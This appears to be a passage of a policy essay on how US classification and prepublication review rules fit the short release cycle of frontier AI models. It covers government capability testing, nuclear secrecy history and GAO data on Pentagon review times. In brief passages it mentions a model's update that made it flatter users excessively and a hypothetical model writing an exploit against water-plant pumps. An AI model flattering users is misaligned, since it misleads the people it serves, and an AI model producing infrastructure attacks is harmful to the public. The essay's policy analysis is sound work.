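# Can Government Secrecy Review Keep Pace with Frontier AI Releases?

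## How official secrecy and the testing of frontier models work

Governments test the most capable AI models for abilities that bear on national security, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Some findings would be dangerous to publish, and a government can classify them under the same rules that protect military plans and intelligence sources. People who have worked with official secrets must also submit their writing for review before publishing it. Classification and review both take time, and AI developers replace their strongest models every few months.

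Suppose a tester working for the US government gets early access to a model that its developer plans to release in three weeks. She tests it on a copy of the software that runs the pumps in many water treatment plants. Overnight, the model finds a flaw that nobody had reported and writes a program that uses it to shut the pumps down. Both the plants' operators and an attacker would want to know about this, and the finding will matter much more once the public can use the model.

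The example is invented, but testers do find things of this kind. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses, according to the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, in Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). AISI's public account of the tests is dated 13 April, so a worrying result need not become a secret. What happens to the American tester's result depends on a series of decisions, most of them made by people other than the tester.

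### Testing

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try hard to get the best performance from it. In a cyber evaluation, testers may give the model tasks with a clear test of success, such as reading a protected file on a practice network, and count how often it succeeds. The score applies to one version of the model, using particular tools for a particular length of time, and does not measure how likely anyone is to misuse the model.

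Released models usually refuse to help with an attack, and a refusal would hide what the model is able to do. Developers therefore often give government testers versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement of May 2026 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency. Some evaluations also measure people. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with a model's help and without it, which comes closer to the question of whether the model makes an attack easier. The methods are still unsettled: with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the agency was asking for public comments on a draft as late as 24 November. ("SI" is short for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI.)

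The tester in the example probably works for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the small body within NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, that serves as the AI industry's main point of contact for government testing. According to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), by November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its job as leading unclassified evaluations, with a focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, though its agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings.

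The National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic intelligence and code-breaking, is central to the classified work. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), the NSA's director determines which models count as covered frontier models, meaning those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the science and technology department, has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of trends across two years of tests.

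The timing of a test makes a large difference to what anyone can do with the result. If testing happens before release, the developer can still add a safeguard, warn the makers of the vulnerable software or postpone the release. Testers in both countries depend on the developer's cooperation for this early access. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, but it did so under voluntary agreements, and a developer can decline. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September that AISI would not get access to new models from either company; for Anthropic it was the second such refusal within a month. Early results are also less certain, since the developer may keep adjusting the model until the last day, and the public may never use the exact version tested.

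After a model's release, official testers and outsiders can often test it without the developer's permission. An outsider may independently reach the same finding as the officials, which leaves less for secrecy to protect. Secrecy is harder still when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because users can then run their own copies, which the developer cannot recall. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI jointly tested the model's hacking ability between those dates and reported the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

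### Deciding whether the finding is secret

The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains that Congress has legislated on parts of the subject, but US presidents have more often set the rules for official secrets by executive order. President Barack Obama issued Executive Order 13526 in December 2009, and its text appears in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). Under the order, officials classify information when they decide it must stay secret because its release would damage national security. There are three levels. Information is Confidential if officials could reasonably expect its disclosure to cause damage, Secret if they could reasonably expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they could reasonably expect exceptionally grave damage. At every level, the official who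 classifies the information must be able to identify or describe the damage.

The tester's finding would probably fall within the subjects that officials may classify, which include weapons of mass destruction, infrastructure vulnerabilities, and scientific and technological matters relating to national security. Under the order, officials in significant doubt about whether to classify information should leave it unclassified, and those in doubt about the level should choose the lower one. They may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security, or use secrecy to spare an agency embarrassment. However, they may classify a compilation of individually harmless facts if it reveals something new. A table of test scores could conceivably qualify if it showed an attacker which model to use against which defence.

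The order limits original classification, the first decision that something is secret, to the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials whom the president designates, and subordinates to whom these people delegate the power in writing. Obama named the designated officials in a separate order, the Federal Register's *Original Classification Authority* (2010). *Obama Designates and Limits Original Classifiers*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, counts more than two dozen of them, most with the right to delegate. At the Department of Commerce, only the secretary and specifically chosen delegates hold the power, and none of them may originally classify anything as Top Secret. If the water-plant finding looks serious enough to be Top Secret, somebody outside the tester's department has to decide.

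The tester almost certainly lacks the authority to classify her finding. Executive Order 13526 has a procedure for people in her position, including government contractors and grantees. She must protect the information as the order requires, even though nobody has classified it yet, and promptly send it to the agency with the expertise and authority to classify it. That agency then has 30 days to decide, but the provision sets no automatic outcome if it misses the deadline. Even if she sends the finding the day she makes it, an agency that takes the full 30 days will decide nine days after the developer has released the model.

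A finding can be classified much faster if a classification guide already covers it. These guides set out in advance which facts about a subject are secret, at what level and for how long. An official with authority to classify at the highest level in the guide must approve it personally, and anyone with the right training can then apply it. If a guide already covered working attacks that AI models devise against water systems, the tester could mark her own report the same afternoon. This is derivative classification, the marking of documents that repeat or draw on something already secret, and it needs no original authority. Agencies are supposed to add new original decisions to their guides "on a timely basis", so a second finding of the same kind should move faster than the first. But the AI test results that most deserve attention tend to be those nobody expected, which are the least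 likely to be in a guide.

These rules apply only to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone produces for it. If the developer's engineers had found the same flaw in their own tests, officials ordinarily could not classify the result just because it was dangerous. The same capability may therefore be classified in a government file while a company describes it openly in a safety report. Restricted Data, a category of US nuclear weapons information, is an exception because it is secret by law from the moment it exists.

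### Marking the report and sharing it

If the official classifies the finding as Secret, the report must include the classification level, who made the decision, the reason, and a date or event that ends the secrecy. If the official cannot settle on an earlier date, the term is usually ten years, though it can run to 25. No general-purpose AI model has stayed at the frontier for close to ten years. The official could presumably choose an event such as the model's withdrawal from service, but that would not make the attack program harmless if the pumps still ran the same software.

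The writer must also mark which portions of the report are secret and which are not. Under the order, a small secret part should go in a separate classified addendum whenever practicable, so that the rest can circulate freely. This works well for the water-plant report if the secret is how the attack runs, because the code can go in the addendum while the main text warns that the model finds flaws of this type. It does not help if the official thinks the secret is the model's ability to find such flaws.

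To read the classified part, a person needs a security clearance (formally, a favourable decision on eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know this particular information for a government purpose. Agencies can share the finding within the government fairly easily, because one agency may pass classified information to another without asking the originator, unless the originator has marked it otherwise. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across the government who work on AI and national security.

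Getting the finding to the people who could act on it is harder, because the engineer who could retrain the model or the programmer who could repair the pump software may have no security clearance. Executive Order 14409 provides for officials to share their classified assessments with developers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the officials. Unclassified findings are easier to share. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI credited its work with NIST's testers for insights about two novel vulnerabilities. Sharing with a foreign partner such as AISI requires a legal basis or the originating agency's consent. Information that the British share in confidence is also restricted, because American officials must presume that its unauthorised disclosure would cause damage.

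### Asking to publish

Some weeks later, CAISI may want to publish a version of the report. Its reviewers would then check it for classified information (a security review) and perhaps for unclassified information that is still restricted (a sensitivity review). Or the tester may leave the government and want to write an article about what models can now do to water systems. If she has had access to classified information, her article must first pass prepublication review, an official check that applies to everyone who has or had such access.

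DIA's *Prepublication Review* describes the procedure at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the US military. Everyone who signed the agency's nondisclosure agreement, including contractors and interns, must submit work for review for the rest of their lives. This includes technical papers, opinion articles, blog posts, podcasts and novels. Current staff must submit their drafts over a classified network. A reviewer from the relevant part of the agency checks whether the details would help an adversary, and the review programme's staff consult subject experts and, if necessary, other agencies. They may clear the draft or work out alternative wording with the author, who has 60 business days to appeal. DIA estimates that review takes up to 15 business days for a short article and about 30 to 90 for a book, and it handles official documents first.

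She cannot avoid the review by pointing out that the facts are already public. Under Executive Order 13526, a leak of identical information does not declassify the government's version, and DIA warns its staff that official information stays secret until an authorised official declassifies it, wherever it has appeared. An outside researcher might publish the same attack while she could still be waiting for permission to comment, even if she understands it best.

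An outside researcher with no clearance and no government contract normally doesn't have to submit work for prepublication review. That duty comes from the agreement people sign to gain access to secrets, which the researcher never signed. A contract with an AI developer may require confidentiality, but that is a private obligation the developer can waive. Some government testers may also be free of the review duty if they have only worked on unclassified evaluations, although their agency still controls what it publishes in its own name.

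Officials can use that control to block publication even when nothing is secret. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report in June that the administration had told Commerce's testers to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. In November the Associated Press wrote that the centre had stopped publishing all its research. That claim is probably too broad, since NIST's list of the centre's publications includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August, and new guidance on testing practice. The halt seems to have mainly affected reports about American models.

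If the answer is yes, the tester's article is published, and readers will assume it describes current AI systems. By then the developer may have changed the model she tested, or replaced it with one that does the same thing faster or one that refuses to do it. Can a finding get through these steps while it still describes the models people use?

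## What slow weapons programmes allowed secrecy rules to assume

These steps are long partly because officials designed them around weapons, which take years to build and then stay in service for decades. But the project that did most to shape American secrecy was very fast. The US Army took charge of building an atomic bomb in June 1942 and dropped one on Hiroshima in August 1945. Until that day few people knew the project's purpose, even at the top of the government, as Quist recounts in *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the American system. The bomb's secrets, like those of the slower weapons that followed, stayed valuable for a very long time, and officials who can count on that can let reviewers take months.

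### Nuclear secrets

Physicists themselves began nuclear secrecy. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and by February Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Columbia University, was asking colleagues to withhold results that might help Germany build a bomb. His first attempts failed, but in June 1940 a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit began reviewing papers on nuclear fission before journals published them. Sensitive papers went to a few researchers, and the journals were to publish them eventually with their original dates, so that a physicist who waited for years would still get credit for being first.

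One result American scientists withheld was that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. The graphite result was therefore worth hiding for the whole war.

Congress turned the wartime practice into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. An early draft would have restricted only technical information and left the related basic science free, but legislators could not find a workable line between the two. The final Act covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on producing fissionable material and using it for power. This information, called Restricted Data, is secret automatically, which suggests that Congress cared about speed at least when imposing secrecy, since a new discovery might be too important to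 leave unprotected until an official read about it. Any wait for an official's review comes later, when somebody wants to release the information.

A second Atomic Energy Act, in 1954, made it somewhat easier to release data. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge, could now publish data that posed no "undue risk", a looser test than before. It also had to continuously review its secrets. The definition of Restricted Data hardly changed.

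### How long the secrets last

Most other official secrets fall under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which is still in force. The director of ISOO, the office that oversees classification, cited it as the source of the current rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026). When an official first classifies something, the usual term is ten years and the limit is 25. Separately, records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified at the end of the year in which they turn 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed them.

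Agency heads can exempt some of those records, including any that would help someone develop weapons of mass destruction or that expose current weaknesses in infrastructure. The exemptions generally expire after 50 years. The key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret for 75 years, or longer if a government panel approves. Restricted Data has no expiry date.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 looks like an exception, because its secrecy orders last only a year in peacetime. The Patent Office screens new applications and sends worrying ones to the relevant agency. If that agency finds that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. According to *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026), Congress faced a deadline when it passed the Act, because the coming peace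 treaty with Japan would have ended the wartime orders and exposed the inventions they covered.

Officials must renew each secrecy order every year, but the yearly deadline has not kept the orders short-lived, because officials nearly always renew them. Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,155 orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2023. Over the next year officials imposed 356 new orders and lifted 40. In fiscal 2021 they lifted none. Most of the inventions may have stayed sensitive, since the great majority come from government employees and contractors.

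Weapons often last longer than the secrecy terms. The B61 nuclear bomb has been in the American arsenal since 1968, and the Minuteman III missile, which entered service in 1970, is still on alert. They can also take years to develop. Engineers began full development of one modernised B61, the B61-12, in 2012, and the first finished bomb came off the production line in November 2021. Conventional weapons can be just as slow. The Pentagon chose the design for the F-35 fighter in October 2001, and the Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready in July 2015.

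Some nuclear work was much quicker. President Truman ordered a hydrogen bomb programme in January 1950, and American scientists exploded their first full-scale device in November 1952. But the principles behind that device were still worth protecting decades later, so even in this case a slow review did little harm.

If information stays sensitive for 25 years, a 90-day review uses up about 1% of that time. The engineers who need the information usually have clearances and can keep using it during the review. If a finding about an AI model stays accurate for only six months, the same review uses up half of its useful life.

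### What officials could take for granted

With secrets this durable, officials could assume that the state owned the work or could at least control it. Some nuclear research was private, but the government had strong control over it. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission asked four companies to stop their research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and all four complied. In 2001 the energy secretary declared that private information about a laser enrichment process was Restricted Data.

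The assumption fails for a commercial AI model, which belongs to its developer. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that no existing American law lets officials classify private AI research in general, and that Congress would have to pass one. (A model's correct instructions for building a nuclear weapon would presumably be Restricted Data, whoever owned the model.)

Officials could also assume that few people were able to repeat the work. A nuclear programme needs materials and plants that most governments don't have, let alone individuals. Mark and Scher point out that the physical barriers to AI development are much lower, though less so at the frontier, where training a model takes enormous computing resources. But outsiders can repeat an evaluation on a public model without knowing how the developer built it. The graphite measurement was harder to repeat, as the German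 scientists found.

Perhaps the most important assumption for timing is that the object under review stays the same while reviewers deliberate. For a warhead, this assumption was very safe. Changing a settled design takes another government programme, and the officials who hold the secrets will know about the change. A reviewer who spends three months on an article about the B61 can be confident that the article still describes the bomb.

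A reviewer who spends three months on an article about a commercial AI model can't assume that the model will stay the same during the review. The developer can retrain it, adjust its safeguards, or give it better tools and more time to work on each problem, without changing its name or asking an official. These changes can happen within days. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users found that it had started to flatter them excessively. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. A report on the updated model would have been out of date within a week, even though the product was still called GPT-4o.

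A report delayed by review can overstate or understate the danger. In the water-plant example, the developer might train the model to refuse the attack while the report is still under review. Or the tester might have found that the model could not finish the attack, and better tools might let it succeed a month later. The second error seems worse, because an official who reads the approved report would wrongly believe that the model still can't finish the attack. Reviewers could ask the tester to repeat the test before publication, but a changed result would probably need another review.

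The finding also describes the pump software, which may change much more slowly than the model. If the plants take two years to install a repair, the details of the attack remain dangerous long after the developer has withdrawn the model that devised it. So the assumption can fail for the model and hold for the pump software, which is a reason to review the two parts of a finding separately.

Models with published weights, such as Kimi K3, are more like a warhead, because the developer cannot alter the copies people already have. A finding about the original weights stays true as long as anyone runs them, but users can retrain their copies or attach new tools.

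The same problem affects the legal definitions. The definition of Restricted Data could stay almost the same because the workings of a nuclear weapon don't change from year to year. Mark and Scher expect that an agency regulating AI would often need to revise its criteria. They say each significant rule could spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open to public comment, and up to 90 days in a second review. Agencies can skip the comment period for military matters and emergencies, but under the ordinary procedure a definition could be out of date before it took effect.

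Finally, officials could assume that late release would mainly harm historians, and the system tolerates long delays. Historical releases "stall for decades", according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, largely because the National Archives must refer other agencies' records back to those agencies. ISOO reported more than 1,200 appeals waiting before the panel that makes final declassification decisions, more than half of them because an agency had missed its own deadline.

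Even in the weapons era, secrecy hurt inventors as well as historians. Inventors under secrecy orders may wait decades for a patent, and by then the invention may no longer be worth patenting. When the Federation of American Scientists (2018) asked whether anyone had since patented the inventions released from secrecy that year, the Patent Office had no record of it. With an AI finding, the people who lose out include the plant operators who could have disconnected their pumps and the developer who could have added a safeguard before release.

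### The *Progressive* case

These assumptions could fail in the nuclear field too. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked the magazine *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine agreed and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In 1979 another magazine, *The Progressive*, refused a similar request.

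Howard Morland, who wrote the hydrogen bomb article for The Progressive magazine, had never held a security clearance. He had worked out how the bomb operates from public documents, interviews and visits to nuclear plants. The government argued that the result was Restricted Data regardless of where it came from. On 9 March 1979 Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, temporarily blocked publication, and on 26 March he granted a preliminary injunction that kept the article out of print while the case went on. Such orders are very rare because the US Constitution strongly protects the press from censorship before publication.

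The magazine appealed. On 16 September, before the appeal court had ruled, a Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in nuclear weapons, that contained much of the same information. The government abandoned the case the next day, after the injunction had held for 175 days. *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue.

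Quist describes this as the only time the government has gone to court over Restricted Data against a private party that would not comply. Most people the government asked to keep nuclear information secret did so. The information in this case was almost three decades old, and nothing about the bomb changed during the litigation. The secrecy failed because outsiders could reproduce the work, and the case had given them a reason to try.

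Patent secrecy has a similar weakness. An inventor may publish an invention and still apply for a patent within a year. Nestor argues that a reform in force since 2013 has widened this freedom, especially for publication abroad. The Patent Office may therefore impose a secrecy order on an invention that foreign engineers have already read about.

### Secrets that moved quickly

Secrecy can work quickly. During the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park deciphered German military messages and got the contents to commanders in the field, often within hours. The date of the Normandy landings was a closely guarded secret until the morning of 6 June 1944, when the Germans could see the ships. Mark and Scher note that temporary secrecy of this kind, for things like troop movements, was easier to maintain than permanent secrecy about research, because there was less time for a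 leak. Officials can still make secrecy temporary by setting an early expiry date.

Speed and secrecy did sometimes conflict. Workers on the atomic bomb project were supposed to learn only what their jobs required. Quist records that this rule caused a significant delay at least once and allegedly almost led to a nuclear accident at a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The project still finished in about three years.

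The information that moved quickly in these cases went to people who already had permission to see it. The Bletchley Park codebreakers did not have to prepare their reports for the public, and the British government kept the operation secret until 1974. Officials could handle the water-plant finding just as quickly if only people in the NSA needed it. But the programmer who has to repair the pump software needs it too, and someone must first decide what she is allowed to know.

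## How long classification and prepublication review take, and why

American agencies publish target times for reviewing drafts, but much less about how long reviews actually take. The best data on review times cover audit reports that the Pentagon checks for secrets before Congress's auditors release them. No comparable data exist for AI evaluation findings, so the audit reviews have to serve as a proxy.

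### Official targets

The Defense Intelligence Agency gives some of the most specific estimates. It estimates up to 15 business days for a short item, up to 20 for technical material such as data and charts, and about 30 to 90 for a long or complex item. In calendar time, the shortest estimate is three weeks and the longest is just over four months. The water-plant tester's article would probably count as technical if it included her results.

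These estimates apply to work people write in a private capacity. DIA promises to acknowledge a submission within five business days and to send an update if the review takes more than 30. It also warns that the review may take longer if its funding lapses, if staff are too few or too busy, or if another agency has to see the draft.

The Pentagon's central office for this work is the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review (DOPSR). The Department of Defense's *Prepublication and Security Review of Privately Written Works* (2024) requires authors to submit a speech at least 5 business days before they give it. The minimum is 15 business days for an article or blog post, 20 for a technical paper and 120 for a book, and DOPSR should finish its review within the same periods. In *Timothy Edgar v. Avril Haines*, the federal appeals judge Paul Niemeyer (2021) gave the earlier, shorter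 periods as 10 working days for an article and 30 for a book.

DOPSR wants a complete, final text, so an author can't begin the review while she is still writing. If she hears nothing, she still doesn't have clearance to publish. The rules put some pressure on slow reviewers. When an office expects to take more than 120 business days, a fairly senior official there must explain the delay in writing by day 100. More senior officials must step in if the review is going to pass 180 days, and again at 240. But the same thresholds apply to every kind of work, so an article with a target of 15 business days could wait more than four months before anyone had to explain the delay.

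These rules were meant to be temporary. *DoW Issuances*, a list of current policies from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), gave their expiry date as 8 November 2026.

Since July 2024, a single directive has covered prepublication review at all the US intelligence agencies. Its text appears in *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711* (2025), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees those agencies. Under the directive, agencies should "strive" to finish a review within 30 business days, or 90 days for a book. It sets no deadline for short, urgent items, which agencies should handle as quickly as practicable. A tester at the Department of Commerce whose access to intelligence came through the NSA would send her article to the NSA.

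The common target of 30 business days, or about 42 calendar days, is longer than some agencies' previous targets. Niemeyer recorded a goal of 25 days at the NSA, 30 calendar days at ODNI and, as a general rule, 30 days at the CIA.

### What authors can expect in practice

The CIA now gives a much vaguer estimate. According to its *Prepublication Classification Review Board*, a review may take several weeks to months, even for a routine request such as a résumé. The agency asks people to submit résumés no more than twice a year to help keep waiting times down. The security writer Christopher Burgess has reported a CIA advisory that manuscript review may take up to a year.

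The Pentagon's prepublication review office, DOPSR, has posted a notice that book-length reviews are "currently taking several months" because submissions have risen. Such warnings suggest that the review-time targets are optimistic for books, but they don't establish an average, and an agency may exaggerate a little so that authors plan for the worst.

Short pieces can be reviewed quickly. An account in The Foreign Service Journal (2014), a magazine for American diplomats, described most State Department reviews as taking just a few weeks and involving no other agency. Department officials could often clear an opinion article in days. But the magazine also reported that the department often missed its 30-day limit. This evidence is old, and the State Department is not an intelligence agency, but it suggests that a three-page article need not take months.

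The government should soon have better figures. Under the 2024 directive, each intelligence agency must log when it receives a draft and when it answers, and give the data to ODNI every year. Pentagon components must also report their dates to DOPSR. Neither set of rules requires anyone to publish the data.

### Four audits of the Pentagon's reviews

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Before it publishes a report on the Pentagon, it sends the Pentagon a draft for comment. Where necessary, GAO also asks for a sensitivity review or, if the draft may contain classified information, a security review. The Pentagon usually has 30 calendar days to comment and complete any review.

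Slow reviews of GAO's drafts were delaying reports that Congress had requested, so Congress told GAO to measure review times every six months for two years. GAO (2025) is the last of the four resulting reports. GAO counted from the day it sent a draft to the day it received the result.

| Period | Sensitivity reviews | Average days | Longest | Security reviews | Average days | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
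| 23 Dec 2022 – 15 May 2023 | 17 | 34 | 60 | 6 | 31 | 60 |
| 16 May – 11 Nov 2023 | 26 | 40 | 118 | 2 | 77 | 114 |
| 12 Nov 2023 – 10 May 2024 | 26 | 41 | 82 | 10 | 44 | 132 |
| 11 May – 6 Nov 2024 | 33 | 54 | 161 | 6 | 74 | 182 |

Every average in the table is above the 30-day deadline. Across the four periods, the 102 sensitivity reviews the Pentagon completed took about 44 days on average, and the 24 security reviews took about 51. It missed the deadline for 73 of the sensitivity reviews and 13 of the security reviews.

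Some of the averages for security reviews rest on too few cases to mean much by themselves. The 77 days that GAO reported for the second period is the average of two drafts, which took 39 and 114 days. GAO also calculated that the average security review became 138% longer over the two years, based on six reviews at the start and six at the end. One of the last six took 182 days, and without it the final average would be about 52 days. The 58% rise in sensitivity review times is more convincing because it rests on more cases.

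Security reviews could also be fairly quick. Of the ten that GAO counted in the third period, five met the deadline, taking about 22 days on average. The five late ones averaged about 66 days. The average for all ten was about 44 days, which is a poor estimate for most of these drafts.

The slowest security review took 182 days, for a draft about replacing strategic aircraft. The sensitivity review of a missile defence draft took 161 days. The draft closest in subject to the water-plant finding was probably the one on cyber threats to operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment such as pumps. The Pentagon's sensitivity review of that draft took 57 days.

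In the final period GAO granted extensions for 22 reviews, and the Pentagon met the new deadline for only eight of them. For one report the Pentagon asked for six extensions and missed every new deadline. GAO eventually published three reports without the Pentagon's comments. It can't publish without a security review, even when the review is late, because it has no authority to decide what is classified.

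These figures may not carry over directly to an AI finding. A tester's finding may be only a few pages long, whereas a GAO report is usually much longer and covers a whole programme. In other ways GAO has the easier task, because a law backs its deadline and it goes over the facts with Pentagon officials weeks or months before it sends the draft. A former tester who submits an article by herself has neither advantage. The audits also cover only the Pentagon, and the Department of Commerce or the NSA may be faster or slower.

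### The delays in *Edgar v. Haines*

Five former officials described longer waits in a lawsuit against the CIA, the NSA, ODNI and the Pentagon. Timothy Edgar, formerly of ODNI, submitted a book about surveillance in October 2016 and received a decision in January 2017. Richard Immerman, also formerly of ODNI, waited from January to July 2013 for a decision on his history of the CIA. Mark Fallon's book was with the Pentagon from January to August 2017. Melvin Goodman said the CIA had typically reviewed his books in less than two months but took 11 months for the latest.

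After those six months, Immerman appealed the cuts and eventually published roughly 80% of the material that the agencies had first removed. The fifth plaintiff, the former Marine officer Anuradha Bhagwati, published her memoir without submitting it for review.

The official target in each of these cases was about 30 days, although the CIA and ODNI allowed for exceptions. All the waits are allegations that no trial tested, and people rarely sue over a prompt review. The waits were for books, but the prospect of delay seems to have discouraged shorter writing too. Fallon said he had turned down offers to write opinion pieces, partly because of possible delays. Goodman worried that late approval would make his work less relevant to "quickly evolving public debates".

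The US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit ruled against the five plaintiffs in June 2021. Niemeyer, writing for all three judges, agreed that the review system could plausibly deter an ordinary person from speaking, so the plaintiffs had the right to sue. But the court upheld the lower court's decision that the system was a reasonable way to protect secrets. It said the plaintiffs had given up their right to object to the basic requirement of review when they signed nondisclosure agreements.

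The plaintiffs had complained specifically that the agencies had no binding deadlines, and the ruling did not impose any. Their case was harder to win because they challenged the whole system rather than the handling of one draft. According to the Knight Institute's *Edgar v. Haines*, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022, just over three years after the plaintiffs filed it.

### Asking for a secret to be released

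An outsider who wants to read a classified finding will probably wait much longer. Anyone may ask an agency to review a particular classified record for release, a procedure called mandatory declassification review. The agency normally has a year to give its first answer. If it misses that deadline, the requester can appeal to the interagency panel that makes the final decision.

This panel has the backlog of more than 1,200 appeals. Hundreds of those requesters had already waited through one official time limit before joining the panel's queue. A journalist could use this procedure to ask for the water-plant report, but a one-year limit is little help to someone asking about a current model.

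### Why reviews take so long

A draft often touches on several agencies' secrets, and each agency may want to see it. Under the 2024 directive, the agency that receives a draft should refer it to the others within 10 business days, and they should answer within 15. That can take 25 of the 30 business days before the first agency has combined the answers. It may not reply to the author until the slowest agency has responded.

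Edgar's book went from ODNI to both the CIA and the NSA, and Immerman's went to the CIA. Just Security's *The New Intelligence Community Directive on Prepublication Review*, a legal commentary, calls such referrals a major source of past delay. Agencies have little reason to pass a draft on promptly, and those that receive it don't seem to follow the deadlines they would apply to their own authors. The water-plant article could need approval from the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security, and perhaps from the Environmental Protection Agency, which oversees water systems.

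Referral slows review even within one military service. At Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, 88 ABW's *Security and Policy Review* says that sending a case to higher headquarters will "significantly increase the review time". An author who wants an answer in ten working days or less must supply a letter from a commander or director justifying the rush.

The Pentagon itself puts more weight on the time that its senior leaders took to review the response. In its reply to the last audit, which GAO printed, it called this "by far the factor with the most impact". It also listed the reviews themselves, the need to coordinate several components, and changes in which office was responsible.

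The dates in the audit give this some support. In the final period, 13 of the 29 late sensitivity reviews took exactly as many days as the Pentagon's comments on the same report. The Pentagon probably held both until its leaders had approved the comments. If so, the average of 54 days overstates how long the search for sensitive information takes. An article by a former tester shouldn't need a reply from the department's leaders, but an official report that an American company's model can shut down water plants would probably attract their attention.

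#### The argument about markings

The Pentagon has also blamed GAO. In its response to the first audit, quoted in Rowland's *Department of Defense missed half of watchdog deadlines so far this year*, the Pentagon complained that GAO sent drafts without portion markings, the labels that show which paragraphs are secret, and without consistent lists of sources. It said reviewers then had to do "an extensive amount of research" and consult widely to find out where each fact came from.

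GAO disagreed with much of this. It said that for nearly five years it had sent a list of classified sources with every classified draft and had offered to go through them with reviewers, who did not always accept. It pointed out that it has no power to classify anything, while the Pentagon's security staff have the training and the classification guides. GAO later found that 21 of 43 late sets of comments concerned drafts that needed no security or sensitivity review, so missing markings couldn't explain those delays.

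In August 2024 GAO nevertheless told its staff to add tentative markings to drafts that needed a security review. The Pentagon reported that drafts with correct source citations were now meeting the 30-day deadline. GAO had not tracked this itself, and the final audit covers only about three months under the new policy. The claim is still plausible, because a reviewer who can see which Secret document a sentence comes from has much less to look up.

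An AI tester could mark her draft the same way if she knew which facts came from classified files. A result is a harder case if she produced it herself and no earlier document mentions it.

#### A subject without a guide

The GAO drafts were mostly about familiar military subjects such as fighter aircraft, submarines and missile defence, for which reviewers could consult classification guides. A new AI capability may not be in any guide, and an agency can take 30 days just to decide whether it is secret. Reviewing the most novel AI findings may therefore take longer than reviewing the GAO drafts did.

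The reviewer may also lack access to the relevant secret. For example, the capability threshold for a covered frontier model is classified. A reviewer who doesn't know the threshold can't easily tell whether a table of scores reveals it, so she would have to consult someone who knows it.

#### Too few reviewers

People from different parts of the CIA originally reviewed submissions part-time. As submissions grew, the agency created a full-time board in 2007 and put its members in one place to speed up their work, according to Intelligence Community News' *How the CIA’s Publications Review Board safeguards the nation*. The CIA still gives the volume of requests as one reason for long waits. GAO recorded that the Pentagon mentioned staff workload and leave in its reply to the second audit.

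Review can also take a lot of work. According to Just Security, two career officials spent hundreds of hours reviewing successive versions of a memoir by John Bolton, a former national security adviser to President Trump. One of them spent about a dozen hours going through it line by line with Bolton. Few AI findings would need that much work, but a reviewer still has to understand what the test measured and what an attacker could do with the result.

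Adding people to a review can make this worse. The 2024 directive allows only people necessary for the review to see a draft, partly to protect authors from officials who might object to their opinions. That is a sensible protection, but it means an agency can't send a difficult draft to everyone who might know the answer.

#### Leaks and delays have different consequences

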